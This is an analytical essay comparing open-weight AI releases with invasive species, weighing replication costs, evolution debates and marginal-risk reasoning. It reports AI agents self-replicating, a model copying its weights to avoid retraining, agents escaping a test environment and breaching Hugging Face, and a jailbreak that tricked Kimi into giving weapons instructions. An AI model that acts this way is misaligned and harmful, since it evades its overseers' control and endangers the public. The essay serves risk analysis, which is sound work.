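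Finding so many targets would be much harder. A suitable machine must be reachable and have a flaw the agent can exploit, powerful chips and enough free storage. Only a small share of internet servers have such chips. The experiment named each target and put the necessary login details where a successful intruder could find them, which real systems rarely do. Air and colleagues think finding targets is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether agents could do it.

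AISI's RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover a wider range of the necessary skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. Air and colleagues report that in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Because AISI scored the skills separately, a model could do well on most of them and still fail the whole sequence. If a model succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time.

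AISI also reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. These figures show growing ability under test conditions. Like the Palisade results, they do not measure R.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, analyzed "rogue replication" as a separate class of threat. Its analysis concerns agents that can acquire resources and evade shutdown as well as copy files, so it emphasizes conditions that the copying experiments leave out. An agent that copied itself successfully every time would still die out if it could not pay for computers or if defenders removed copies faster than it replaced them.

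Developers once gave autonomous replication more weight in deciding on safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy initially listed it as a reason for stronger protection, but later versions downgraded it and then dropped it from that list. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Air and colleagues describe both changes. Given these changes, a developer's decision to release a model may be weak evidence about whether the model can replicate.

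### The cost of staying alive

The smaller Qwen models can run on one A100, a data-centre chip that cloud companies rent out for $1–2 an hour, or about $730–1,460 a month. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of the more powerful H100 chips, which together cost $3,650–5,840 a month. An agent that rents its computer must earn at least its rent to keep running, and to reproduce it must also earn enough to start its successor.

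A copy of one of the largest open-weight models would need vastly more income than a copy of a small Qwen model. For Kimi K3, Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 specialised chips, which would cost about $117,000–187,000 a month if each chip cost as much as an H100. The actual price could differ substantially, but it would still be far higher than for a small Qwen model. Kimi K3's weights also take up 13 times as much space as those of Qwen3.5-122B, so copying them would take longer on the same connection.

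*The Next Ecology*, a forum post, estimates without giving a source that the equipment for a leading model costs about a million dollars. It still guesses that self-replicating weights will appear by the end of 2027, partly because a model might earn enough online to cover its costs. The guess depends on open models of a given ability becoming cheaper to run, which could happen well before the largest models become cheap.

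Few machines can run a large model. Small models can run on many more, including, Air and colleagues estimate, consumer computers with the best graphics cards. But small models may be worse at earning money and finding targets, and so at getting onto those machines. The released model most likely to establish itself may therefore be neither the largest nor the most capable.

Stealing computing capacity avoids the rent but gives the owner a reason to intervene, because the machine slows down, its chips run hot and the electricity bill rises. Copying the model also involves a large transfer, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. These signs are much easier to spot on a home computer than in a company that moves AI models around every day. An agent might last longer in such a company, but those companies are also the most likely to employ people who know what to look for.

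### Agents that leave the weights behind

An agent can avoid most of these hardware costs by using a model that somebody else runs. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, defines each agent largely through a few text files that contain its instructions, personality and notes. These files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B's weights. To replicate, the agent would copy them to an inexpensive server, install OpenClaw and send its requests to a hosted model.

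An agent that calls a hosted model is almost trivial to copy, but keeping the copies running is harder. Each copy needs an account with a company that hosts models, which the company can close. If most copies relied on one closed model, its developer could stop them all at once. Each copy would also have to pay for its requests, so an agent that thought for longer would need more income.

Open weights weaken that control even when the agent never downloads them. Several companies may host the same open model, so an agent that loses one account could move to another host and keep using the same model. To stop it, hosts would have to cooperate, or at least recognise the agent independently. That is harder than blocking a known computer virus because an agent can rewrite its instructions and because ordinary customers also run automated agents all day.

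Lightweight agents might therefore reach an R above one sooner than self-copying models, although nobody has measured R for either. These agents could also use a strong hosted model when they can afford it and a small local one when they lose access.

### Whether agents would keep copying

The agents in the Palisade experiment copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to try. They cite Zhang and others (2025), who found that more than half of the models tested attempted self-replication when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with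 0.5% in the control condition.

These results show that circumstances can bring out such behaviour, but they don't show what causes it. *Instrumental succession* argues that reported self-preservation in AI is better explained as imitation of human behaviour in the training text than as a drive the systems have developed. That may well be right, and if so, it gives us reason to expect the behaviour to disappear when the scenario around the model changes.

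Whether a population sustains itself, though, may depend less on where the behaviour came from than on whether it passes reliably from copy to copy. In the chain across four machines, every copy received the original prompt, so an instruction that a human wrote once served the same purpose as an instinct. A person could therefore deliberately start a population of agents that have no desire to survive, as long as their instructions keep leading them to make more agents.

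### Domesticated or feral?

Natural selection could make such a population more dangerous over time. If copies varied, passed on their differences and survived at different rates, the variants best at surviving would become more common. In 2026, *PNAS* published an exchange about how close AI is to evolving this way.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings. In "breeder" scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as they do with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and humans gradually lose control. They warn that trends such as self-improving agents and automated searches for better models could push AI from breeder towards ecosystem scenarios. Their main concern is AI's ability to evolve, which they think could become dangerous before AI reaches human-level intelligence.

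There are good reasons not to assume that developers will control AI the way breeders control crops and livestock. Farmers have selected cows for milk and plants for larger fruit, traits that don't help the organism escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. If a more capable model is also better at getting around restrictions, a developer can weaken its own control by selecting for what customers want. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also stresses how quickly AI could evolve. AI systems could pass on improvements they had learned and redesign themselves, whereas organisms mostly have to wait for useful mutations.

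If defenders remove 99% of a population of agents, the remaining 1% may contain a disproportionate number that are hard to detect, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The analogy holds only if agents differ in ways that their copies inherit. If all the agents are identical and the survivors were merely lucky, the next generation will be no harder to find.

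Digital evolution has already produced parasites. In Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small pieces of self-copying code competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved to use their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own, and others evolved resistance, though nobody had programmed either trait. But these were tiny programs in a closed system built for replication. Tierra shows what selection can do once reproduction takes few resources, not that large language models can reproduce with few enough resources outside such a system.

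The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts much of this account but argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI is not close to the dangerous setting, because humans still decide which systems survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the most advanced examples in the debate, rewrites its own agents and keeps the versions that do well on programming tests, but people chose those tests. Boudry would call an AI "feral" only if it reproduced without human supervision.

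Boudry argues that the thousands of people who modify and choose among open-weight models are still acting as breeders, even though no one controls them centrally. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and they bred animals to suit different preferences. Someone who modifies a model for fraud also selects it for a human purpose. That person may cause serious harm, but calling the model "selfish" would hide who is responsible.

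He also disputes that greater intelligence brings a wish to escape. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Language-model developers notice apparent deception and train against it, so for now it tends to make a model less likely to be kept. The chess example is limited because those programs have no access to the outside world, while an agent may have a browser, a bank account and permission to run commands. The retraining argument is stronger for closed models, because developers can't retrain copies of an open model that other people already hold.

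Boudry thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release feral AI, by accident or on purpose. If that happened, he would expect an arms race rather than human extinction. Computer viruses have adapted to defences for decades without permanently defeating them, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is a reason to doubt that feral AI would cause extinction, but not a reason to expect little damage.

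Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put more weight on uncertainty in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Developers have to judge complex systems largely by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. The three argue that regulators should act before the danger becomes obvious, because society could collapse and waiting for clear evidence could leave too little time to respond. This argument does not require AI to be feral today.

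They also cite the self-replication experiments as evidence that the transition is becoming possible. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that their original article acknowledged that humans still maintained AI systems and that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. The Palisade study came out less than three weeks later and weakened the second reservation. But its agents were following an explicit order on specially prepared machines, so the study is much better evidence that agents can replicate than that a population is beginning to establish itself.

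Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that judging by outward behaviour is normal in domestication, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes. He also objects to a general precautionary principle because refusing a technology can also do harm. His example is the lives lost to air pollution where countries avoided nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The two sides therefore agree about the most dangerous act and disagree mainly about how close current methods bring us to it.

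That disagreement matters less for open-weight releases than it may seem, because a population can persist without evolving if each copy reliably replaces itself and conditions stay the same. Models can also evolve under human selection without being able to survive on their own. Even if Boudry is right that today's model variants are domesticated, a person could still launch one with instructions to spread.

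### Observations that would settle the dispute

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties: the ability to create new instances, changes that persist from one instance to the next, a way of producing variation, selection between variants, and access to an environment such as the internet or cloud computers. A system with all five could contain a working evolutionary loop. Many agents already have some of these properties, so finding all five together is more informative than finding any one.

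The most direct evidence would come from tracking a group of agents after their operator stopped paying for them and stopped restarting failed ones. If the agents still depended on human support, their numbers should decline. If their numbers held steady or rose for many generations, and no one else was supplying computers or new copies, they would meet the biological definition of establishment. A brief rise would be weaker evidence, because the agents might only be using up a few easy targets.

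To find out whether the population was evolving, researchers would need to compare the variants that spread with those that disappeared. If variants spread because users preferred them, for example for their lower cost or better answers, Boudry's comparison with breeding would fit. If variants that were hard to remove passed that trait to their copies and became more common even though nobody preferred them, Müller and his co-authors would be right that the ecosystem setting had arrived. Rana and Singh want developers to record changes to prompts, memories, tools and model adaptations, which would make this comparison much easier.

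Researchers could also test the claim that selecting for ability erodes control by measuring how easily developers can stop and correct each new generation of models. Steady control as ability rose would mean domestication was working, while a decline despite developers' efforts to preserve control would make the comparison with cattle look too reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an event *The Next Ecology* treats as a turning point. The incident is worrying because it shows that a developer can lose control of agents it is still running, but it doesn't show that the agents could have survived without the developer's computers.

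*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems in theoretical ecology. This approach is appealing because a population can show warning signs while it is still small. A monitor who could estimate R, for instance, would not have to wait for the number of agents to become alarming.

But R would be difficult to estimate from captured agents. Suppose investigators remove 100 copies and find that these had started 80 others. R appears to be 0.8, so the population should die out. If the investigators missed half of the new copies, R is actually 1.6 and the population is growing. The copies they catch are also likely to be those that hide worst and have had the least time to reproduce, so even a complete count of their successors could make a growing population appear to be shrinking.

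## Where does the comparison with invasions break down?

Most differences between a model file and a living organism don't matter for this comparison. Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk*, an opinion piece about comparisons between invasive species and human migrants, argues that an analogy loses its value as a scientific model if it stretches too far or relies on irrelevant features. For open-weight releases, the differences that matter are those that change the chance of lasting harm, or the way it adds up. Some of these make repeated releases less worrying than repeated introductions of a species, some make them more worrying, and others only change what the evidence means.

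### Stored copies don't die by chance

Large introductions do better mainly because small populations are fragile. According to *The spread of non‐native species*, chance events can decide whether a small population survives. A model file faces almost none of these dangers. It can be copied exactly without a mate, and being rare does it no harm. Its disk may fail, but one backup is enough to replace the file.

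Limiting distribution works less well for AI models than for invasive species. Border inspectors who cut an introduction from 1,000 beetles to five greatly reduce the chance that the species will establish itself. A developer who gave its weights to five people instead of a million would get less protection, because any one of the five could put the files online for everybody else.

Extra copies of a model don't help each other survive the way extra beetles do, and they all share the same abilities and flaws. The strong effect of propagule size in Cassey and colleagues' review is therefore a poor guide to what another million downloads would do.

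The number of running copies still matters, since a small population of agents can die out by chance. Popularity also makes a model easier to use, because people write guides for it, fix its software and compress it to run on cheaper machines. This resembles a weak Allee effect, though a skilled attacker could use the model without that help.

Stored weights are more like dormant seeds than founding animals. Botanists distinguish transient seed banks, whose seeds survive in the soil for less than a year, from persistent ones, which last through several growing seasons. *Long-term seed burial reveals differences in the seed-banking strategies* describes growing evidence that persistent seed banks help foreign plants establish themselves and spread. Gioria, Carta and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Persistent soil seed banks promote naturalisation and invasiveness in flowering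 plants*.

The thorny tree *Prosopis juliflora* shows how long such a store can last. *Unraveling the invasiveness of Prosopis juliflora (Neltuma juliflora)* reports densities of up to 50,578 seeds per square metre. After three years, 80% of seeds buried 10 centimetres deep were still alive, compared with 30% of those on the surface. Models predict that the seed bank may take more than 50 years to collapse even after every adult tree is removed. Similarly, downloaded copies of an AI model can remain after its developer deletes the official files or a hosting company stops running it.

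Files last even longer than seeds. If the buried *Prosopis* seeds kept dying at the same rate, about 11% would be left after 30 years, whereas a file that someone kept moving to working disks would be unchanged. People can also copy a file a thousand times without running it, while a seed has to grow into a plant before it can produce more seeds. The comparison overstates the risk in one respect, because a seed germinates without help when it is warm and wet enough, but a stored model does nothing until a person or a program starts it.

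### Spread without escape

People choose, maintain and improve AI models, so a model's rapid spread is not evidence that it could persist without them. Similarly, wheat covers far more land than most weeds do because farmers choose to sow it, not because it has escaped cultivation.

A model can quickly gain a large share of use without becoming hard to displace. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. An ecologist would suspect an invasion if a new plant took over a quarter of a meadow in a month, but these customers had chosen a different model and could switch back just as easily.

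Interest can also fade without anyone removing the model. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1, another Chinese model, had 4.16 times as many downloads as that benchmark a week after release, but only 0.78 times as many after 90 days.

Human control makes releases less worrying as a source of self-sustaining AI, but it does little to reduce misuse, because some of the people choosing models want dangerous traits. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for models altered to stop them refusing requests.

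Cultivation doesn't guarantee containment either. Gardeners planted all the ornamental species in the Hawaiian study on purpose, and 420 of them still formed wild populations. Human demand can supply the repeated introductions that eventually allow an escape. Whether that could happen with AI is part of the dispute over feral agents, which download figures can't settle.

### One use can be enough

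A foreign species usually has to establish itself before it does much damage. If 20 beetles die in their first winter, the crops are safe from them. A model can contribute to a disaster even if only one person is using it.

Mindgard's test of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, shows how little a model needs to spread before it could contribute to serious harm. The security company got past Kimi's restrictions by convincing it that it was in a safe testing environment. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. When it held back from the most directly harmful requests, it wrote a set of instructions for a second, less restricted assistant. CBS News reports that the whole process took a week. Having instructions is still far from carrying out an attack, and the report doesn't say whether anyone checked that they would work. But if they did, someone could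 use them to cause harm regardless of how many other people were running Kimi.

This difference makes repeated releases more worrying, because the stage at which most introduced species fail gives no protection against misuse. It also makes the previous section's evidence less reassuring, since p could be high even if no AI population ever sustained itself.

However, misuse also faces obstacles, and the damage is less likely to grow by itself. Cane toads keep poisoning predators without further help from the people who released them, while a fraudster has to find another victim each time. The exceptions are harms that can spread, such as an engineered virus or a computer worm. In those cases the virus or worm, rather than the model, would establish itself, and it would do so even if the model disappeared.

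### Replaced but still available

Newer models are replacing older ones increasingly quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted only papers that had used a model to produce their results. Use typically rose, peaked and then declined. The time to reach peak use fell from about four years for models released in 2019 to about 18 months for those released in 2023.

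Trišović defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released four years after another would stay in wide use for only about 35% as long. The calculation leaves out recent models that are still gaining users. This might exaggerate the trend, but the trend weakened only modestly when she varied the minimum age for inclusion. The data cover scientists, whose habits may differ from those of companies or criminals.

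When new models displace old ones, the risk of accidents in ordinary use need not grow with each release. Suppose three models are in wide use at any time and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. The total risk is about 3 in 10,000 per year, whether developers replace the three models every year or every five years. Under these assumptions, the risk depends on how many models are in use at once and hardly at all on how many have ever been released.

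Deliberate misuse is different because a model still works after most people have stopped using it. Trišović points out that researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely, which she considers an advantage because it lets them repeat old experiments. Attackers can run them too, but they would normally prefer the best model available, so an old model adds little danger while better ones are public. Old models would matter more if newer ones had safeguards that were hard to remove, or if developers stopped publishing new weights.

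Displacement is also less complete than rankings suggest. Meta's Llama models had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. They still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, even though Meta had released few models in the past year. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in July 2024, had been downloaded 152.4 million times by May 2026, more than any other model in its size class, though this lifetime total does not measure current use.

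*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found old and new versions in use side by side. The paper cautions that its snapshot can't show how quickly users replace one with the other.

Some of a model's knowledge becomes less useful with age. A model that learned about a software flaw in 2026 will be less help with that flaw once most people have installed the fix. Knowledge of chemistry or biology doesn't go out of date in this way.

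### The same tools for defenders

An open-weight release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, whereas native animals gain new ways to resist an introduced species only slowly, through evolution.

The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion. Staff then wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done and which credentials they had reached.

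Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

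The attack came from closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. An open model helped the defenders.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a general version of this argument in a letter that month. CBS News quotes their claim that open models "broaden defensive capability" and help people find and fix security flaws. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Many signatories use or sell open models and Anthropic sells closed ones, so looking at commercial interests doesn't help much in deciding which side is right.

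The Hugging Face case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders, but weaker evidence that they need one. The refusals came from rules that closed providers can change. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access within days through a programme for trusted users. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the article, wants providers to control who gets which capabilities instead of removing their safeguards. That could solve refusals for large companies, though a small firm might struggle to get approval during an attack. It also would not let the firm keep its data on its own machines. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

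Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends on how many successful attacks it would add and how many it helps defenders stop. Suppose a new model would double the number of successful attacks if defenders did not use it. Defenders who used it would have to stop more than half of those attacks to leave the total lower than before. If they stopped 60%, successful attacks would fall by a fifth, and if they stopped 40%, attacks would rise by a fifth. There is no good estimate of the real proportion, and it probably differs between a bank and a village school.

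Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, makes the related argument that everyone can see an open model's own weaknesses, so people can also fix them. A fix protects those who install it, but attackers can keep the old version.

Defensive use of the models also does much more to reduce the risk from repeated releases for hacking than for biology or image abuse. A software company can send a security update to millions of machines in a day, whereas vaccinating a population against a new virus takes months. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake gains almost no protection from access to the same image model.

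### Does each release add less risk, or more?

Defensive use is one reason that p may change over a series of releases. Another is saturation, since a new model gives attackers little new if an equally capable one is already public. But releases can also become more dangerous as models improve.

Ecologists have a similar disagreement about whether each new invader makes the next one more or less harmful. Ricciardi (2026) sets out three possibilities in *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*

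- In the "ecological roulette" model, a fixed share of invaders turns out to be disruptive, so each one adds the same risk on average.
- In the "biotic resistance" model, a community accumulates strong competitors and well-defended prey, which limit later invaders.
- In the "facilitation-synergy" model, invaders help one another or combine with other pressures, and the risk grows faster than their number.

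The three models correspond roughly to a constant, a falling and a rising p. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of model matters. In every column, p is 0.001 for each of the first ten releases, then halves, stays the same or doubles with each further group of ten. The outcomes of the releases are assumed to be independent.

| Releases so far | Cumulative risk if p halves | Cumulative risk if p is constant | Cumulative risk if p doubles |
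|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 27% |
| 70 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 73% |

If p halves with each group, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many releases follow. If p doubles instead, it reaches 6.4% by the seventh group, and most of the risk comes from the last 20 releases. The doubling has to stop by the eleventh group, where p would pass 100%.

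Ricciardi favours the roulette and synergy models over biotic resistance. He cites data from 17 lakes, seas and other aquatic systems, in which there was about one additional high-impact invader for every ten additional established species. High-impact species were those that had severely reduced or wiped out a native population. The relationship was close, but the data compare different ecosystems and don't follow one over time. Ricciardi acknowledges that data tracking a single ecosystem are scarce. We also can't use the 10% as a value for p, because it leaves out the species that arrived and died out.

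Evidence is mixed on whether invaders worsen one another's effects. On oceanic islands, the proportion of bird species that recently went extinct rises faster than the number of introduced predatory mammals. But a review Ricciardi cites found that invaders more often offset one another's effects. He replies that even if later invaders do less damage on average, they will keep accumulating as long as people introduce them, and any of them could be disruptive. The simulation by Vedder and colleagues is consistent with that reply, since ten times as many arriving plants produced almost four times as many invaders.

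For AI, the evidence on saturation is mixed. Many releases are close substitutes for existing models, which is a good reason to expect it. But a model that only matches its rivals' abilities can still add risk by being cheaper to run, and the best models keep improving. In Lambert and Brand's data, the top Chinese open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines standard tests, quadrupled in the 18 months to January 2026. Later releases were therefore far from being copies of earlier ones, though the danger didn't necessarily quadruple too.

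Releases also build on each other. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on the output of its R1 model, a technique called distillation. One of the resulting models, based on Qwen, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. A developer can therefore publish an advance that improves other companies' earlier models as well as its own.

The most plausible pattern may be that risk rises in steps. The first open model with a dangerous new ability would add a lot of risk, and later ones would add little until the next such ability appeared. If one release in each group of ten had a 1% chance of leading to lasting harm and the other nine had a 0.01% chance each, that one release would account for about 92% of the group's expected harm. An average p for the group would be correct, but it wouldn't show which release carried most of the risk.

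Combinations are harder to foresee. Ricciardi's example is the repeated mass deaths of water birds on the Great Lakes. Invasive mussels filter the water and let in more light, so more algae grow on the bottom. In late summer the algae rot and use up the oxygen, which lets botulism bacteria multiply. Mussels take in the bacteria, an invasive fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and loons eat the fish and die. The same species had lived together in Europe for decades without any record of such deaths, so nobody could have predicted them from experience there.

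Open models might combine in a similar way if one were good at finding software flaws, another at deceiving employees, and a third at coordinating the work. Testing each model separately would not reveal what the three could do together. This is a reason to doubt that their combined risk equals the sum of their individual risks, but it is speculative, since the Great Lakes example doesn't show how common such combinations are among AI models.

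Ricciardi also describes "sleeper" populations, which seem harmless for years or even centuries until a change in climate or the arrival of another species makes them disruptive. Better tools could do the same to a stored model. Other invaders do great damage at first and then decline. A model that was dangerous mainly because it could exploit old security flaws would probably follow that course.

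### Benefits

Most invasion models include only damage, although the mathematics of repeated introductions applies equally to species that people want. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* applies the same reasoning to insects that people release to control pests. A propagule-pressure calculation gives the chance of establishment but doesn't show whether establishment would be good or bad.

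Open-weight models bring large benefits. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, though the figure is Revolut's own and doesn't show whether the quality of the work changed. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Users can also adapt the models to their needs, and competition from them puts pressure on the prices of closed ones.

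These benefits don't lower p. A bank's savings don't make an attack on a hospital less likely, and the people who benefit from a release may not be the ones it harms. But the benefits do affect how much people lose when a release is prevented. Keeping an unwanted beetle out of a country usually deprives nobody of anything, but many people would lose something they use if a model's weights were kept private.

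People value some introduced species, such as European honeybees and the chinook salmon that support a Great Lakes fishery worth billions of dollars. Ricciardi responds by citing studies suggesting that invaders do more harm than good to native biodiversity overall, and he notes that new arrivals can destroy the benefits of earlier ones. Varroa mites spread viruses that kill honeybees, and quagga mussels eat the plankton on which the salmon's food supply depends. The argument about overall harm doesn't carry over to AI, because it relies on native species having evolved without the newcomers. The argument about new arrivals might, since a disaster involving one open model could lead governments to restrict all open models, including those that had done only good.

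Saturation reduces the added benefit of a release as well as the added risk. If a new model adds almost no risk because people can already download an equally capable one, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. The exception is a model that is cheaper or easier to run, but that would help attackers too.

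## What does the comparison imply for decisions about release?

Developers usually decide about one model at a time. Many consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it would add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one way to judge an open-weight release, but warns that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large one. A port would have a similar problem if its inspectors checked only whether each ship carried many more foreign larvae than the last.

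### The moving baseline

Suppose developers publish a model only if it raises the risk of some kind of attack by no more than 2% compared with the best model already available. If the risk starts at 100, 20 such releases can raise it to about 149 (100 × 1.02^20), even though every developer followed the rule. If the developers had instead agreed to keep the risk no more than 5% above the original 100, a third 2% increase would have exceeded the limit.

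The baseline is the level that a developer measures from. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the possible result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises undetected.

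Some developers allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by the research organisation GovAI. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company cite a small increase in risk relative to competitors as a reason to deploy a model, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports. If everyone adopted such a rule, the least careful developer would gradually set the standard for the rest. An open-weight model would set an especially low standard because people can remove its safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore object to comparing a new model with every model already in circulation.

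Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common danger, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. A 5% rise means 50,000 more deaths a year if the danger already kills a million people annually, but only one more every two years if it kills ten.

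If the baseline is fixed at 2023, by 2030 it will be hard to say what an attacker could have done with 2023 technology, and defences will have changed too. It is also hard to tell from a comparison with 2023 what one more release would change. Developers need the marginal risk to see what their own decision affects and the total risk to see whether the situation is still acceptable, so it would make sense to publish both.

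### If someone else will publish it anyway

The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one appears elsewhere. How much it achieves depends on how likely an equivalent is to appear, and how soon. Suppose a model would add 3 percentage points of risk a year for three years, or 9 in total. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent after four months, withholding the model avoids only 1 point. If there is instead a 50% chance that the rival publishes after four months and a 50% chance that nobody publishes an equivalent in those three years, withholding the model avoids 5 points on average.

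Even a short delay has some value if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

The argument becomes much weaker when every developer relies on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ten developers with equivalent models could each correctly conclude that publishing would change nothing because the other nine were about to publish, yet the ten releases together would account for all the added risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a starker example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

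*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk. It imagines a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. But a second laboratory with equally poor security would raise the yearly chance to about 21%, so its marginal risk would be almost as large as the first one's, and an assessment of marginal risk would correctly identify it as dangerous.

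Marginal risk is a more misleading concept when the risks overlap, as in an example from the comments on *marginal risk is bs*. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%. Each can therefore truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points, although the risk would disappear if all three stopped.

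### When the least cautious developer decides

A developer that withholds a model cannot stop others from publishing something similar. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, examines groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all the members mean well and their judgements are right on average, the member who most overestimates the benefits will tend to be the one who acts.

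Suppose several developers have equivalent models, and publishing one would do 1 unit of net harm. Each developer separately estimates the net benefit, with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 1), and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

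Developers could correct for this by requiring a higher estimated benefit before publishing, much as a sensible auction bidder bids less because the winner has usually overvalued the item. In the example, ten developers could reduce the chance of a mistaken release back to 16% if each published only when its estimate was above about 1.1 units. This would seldom prevent a good release, since at least one of the ten would still publish more than 99% of the time if publishing had a net benefit of 1 unit. But if only one developer became this cautious, the chance of a mistaken release would fall only from 82% to 79%.

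Bostrom and his co-authors therefore suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, or defer to what the group or an accepted institution would decide. Either would be difficult for competing companies. Developers also differ in what they value and how much they earn from a release, so a release by the least cautious developer may not be a mistake by its own standards. Conversely, if several governments could each veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would lose too many useful models.

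*Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025 of how far developers' release decisions can diverge. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the higher score doesn't mean R1 was as dangerous.

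### Can a developer ignore a very small risk?

A developer might still reply that the risk from its own model is too small to matter. Philosophers have debated for centuries whether small enough risks can be ignored. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He chose that figure because it was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die in the next day, which men of that age don't worry about.

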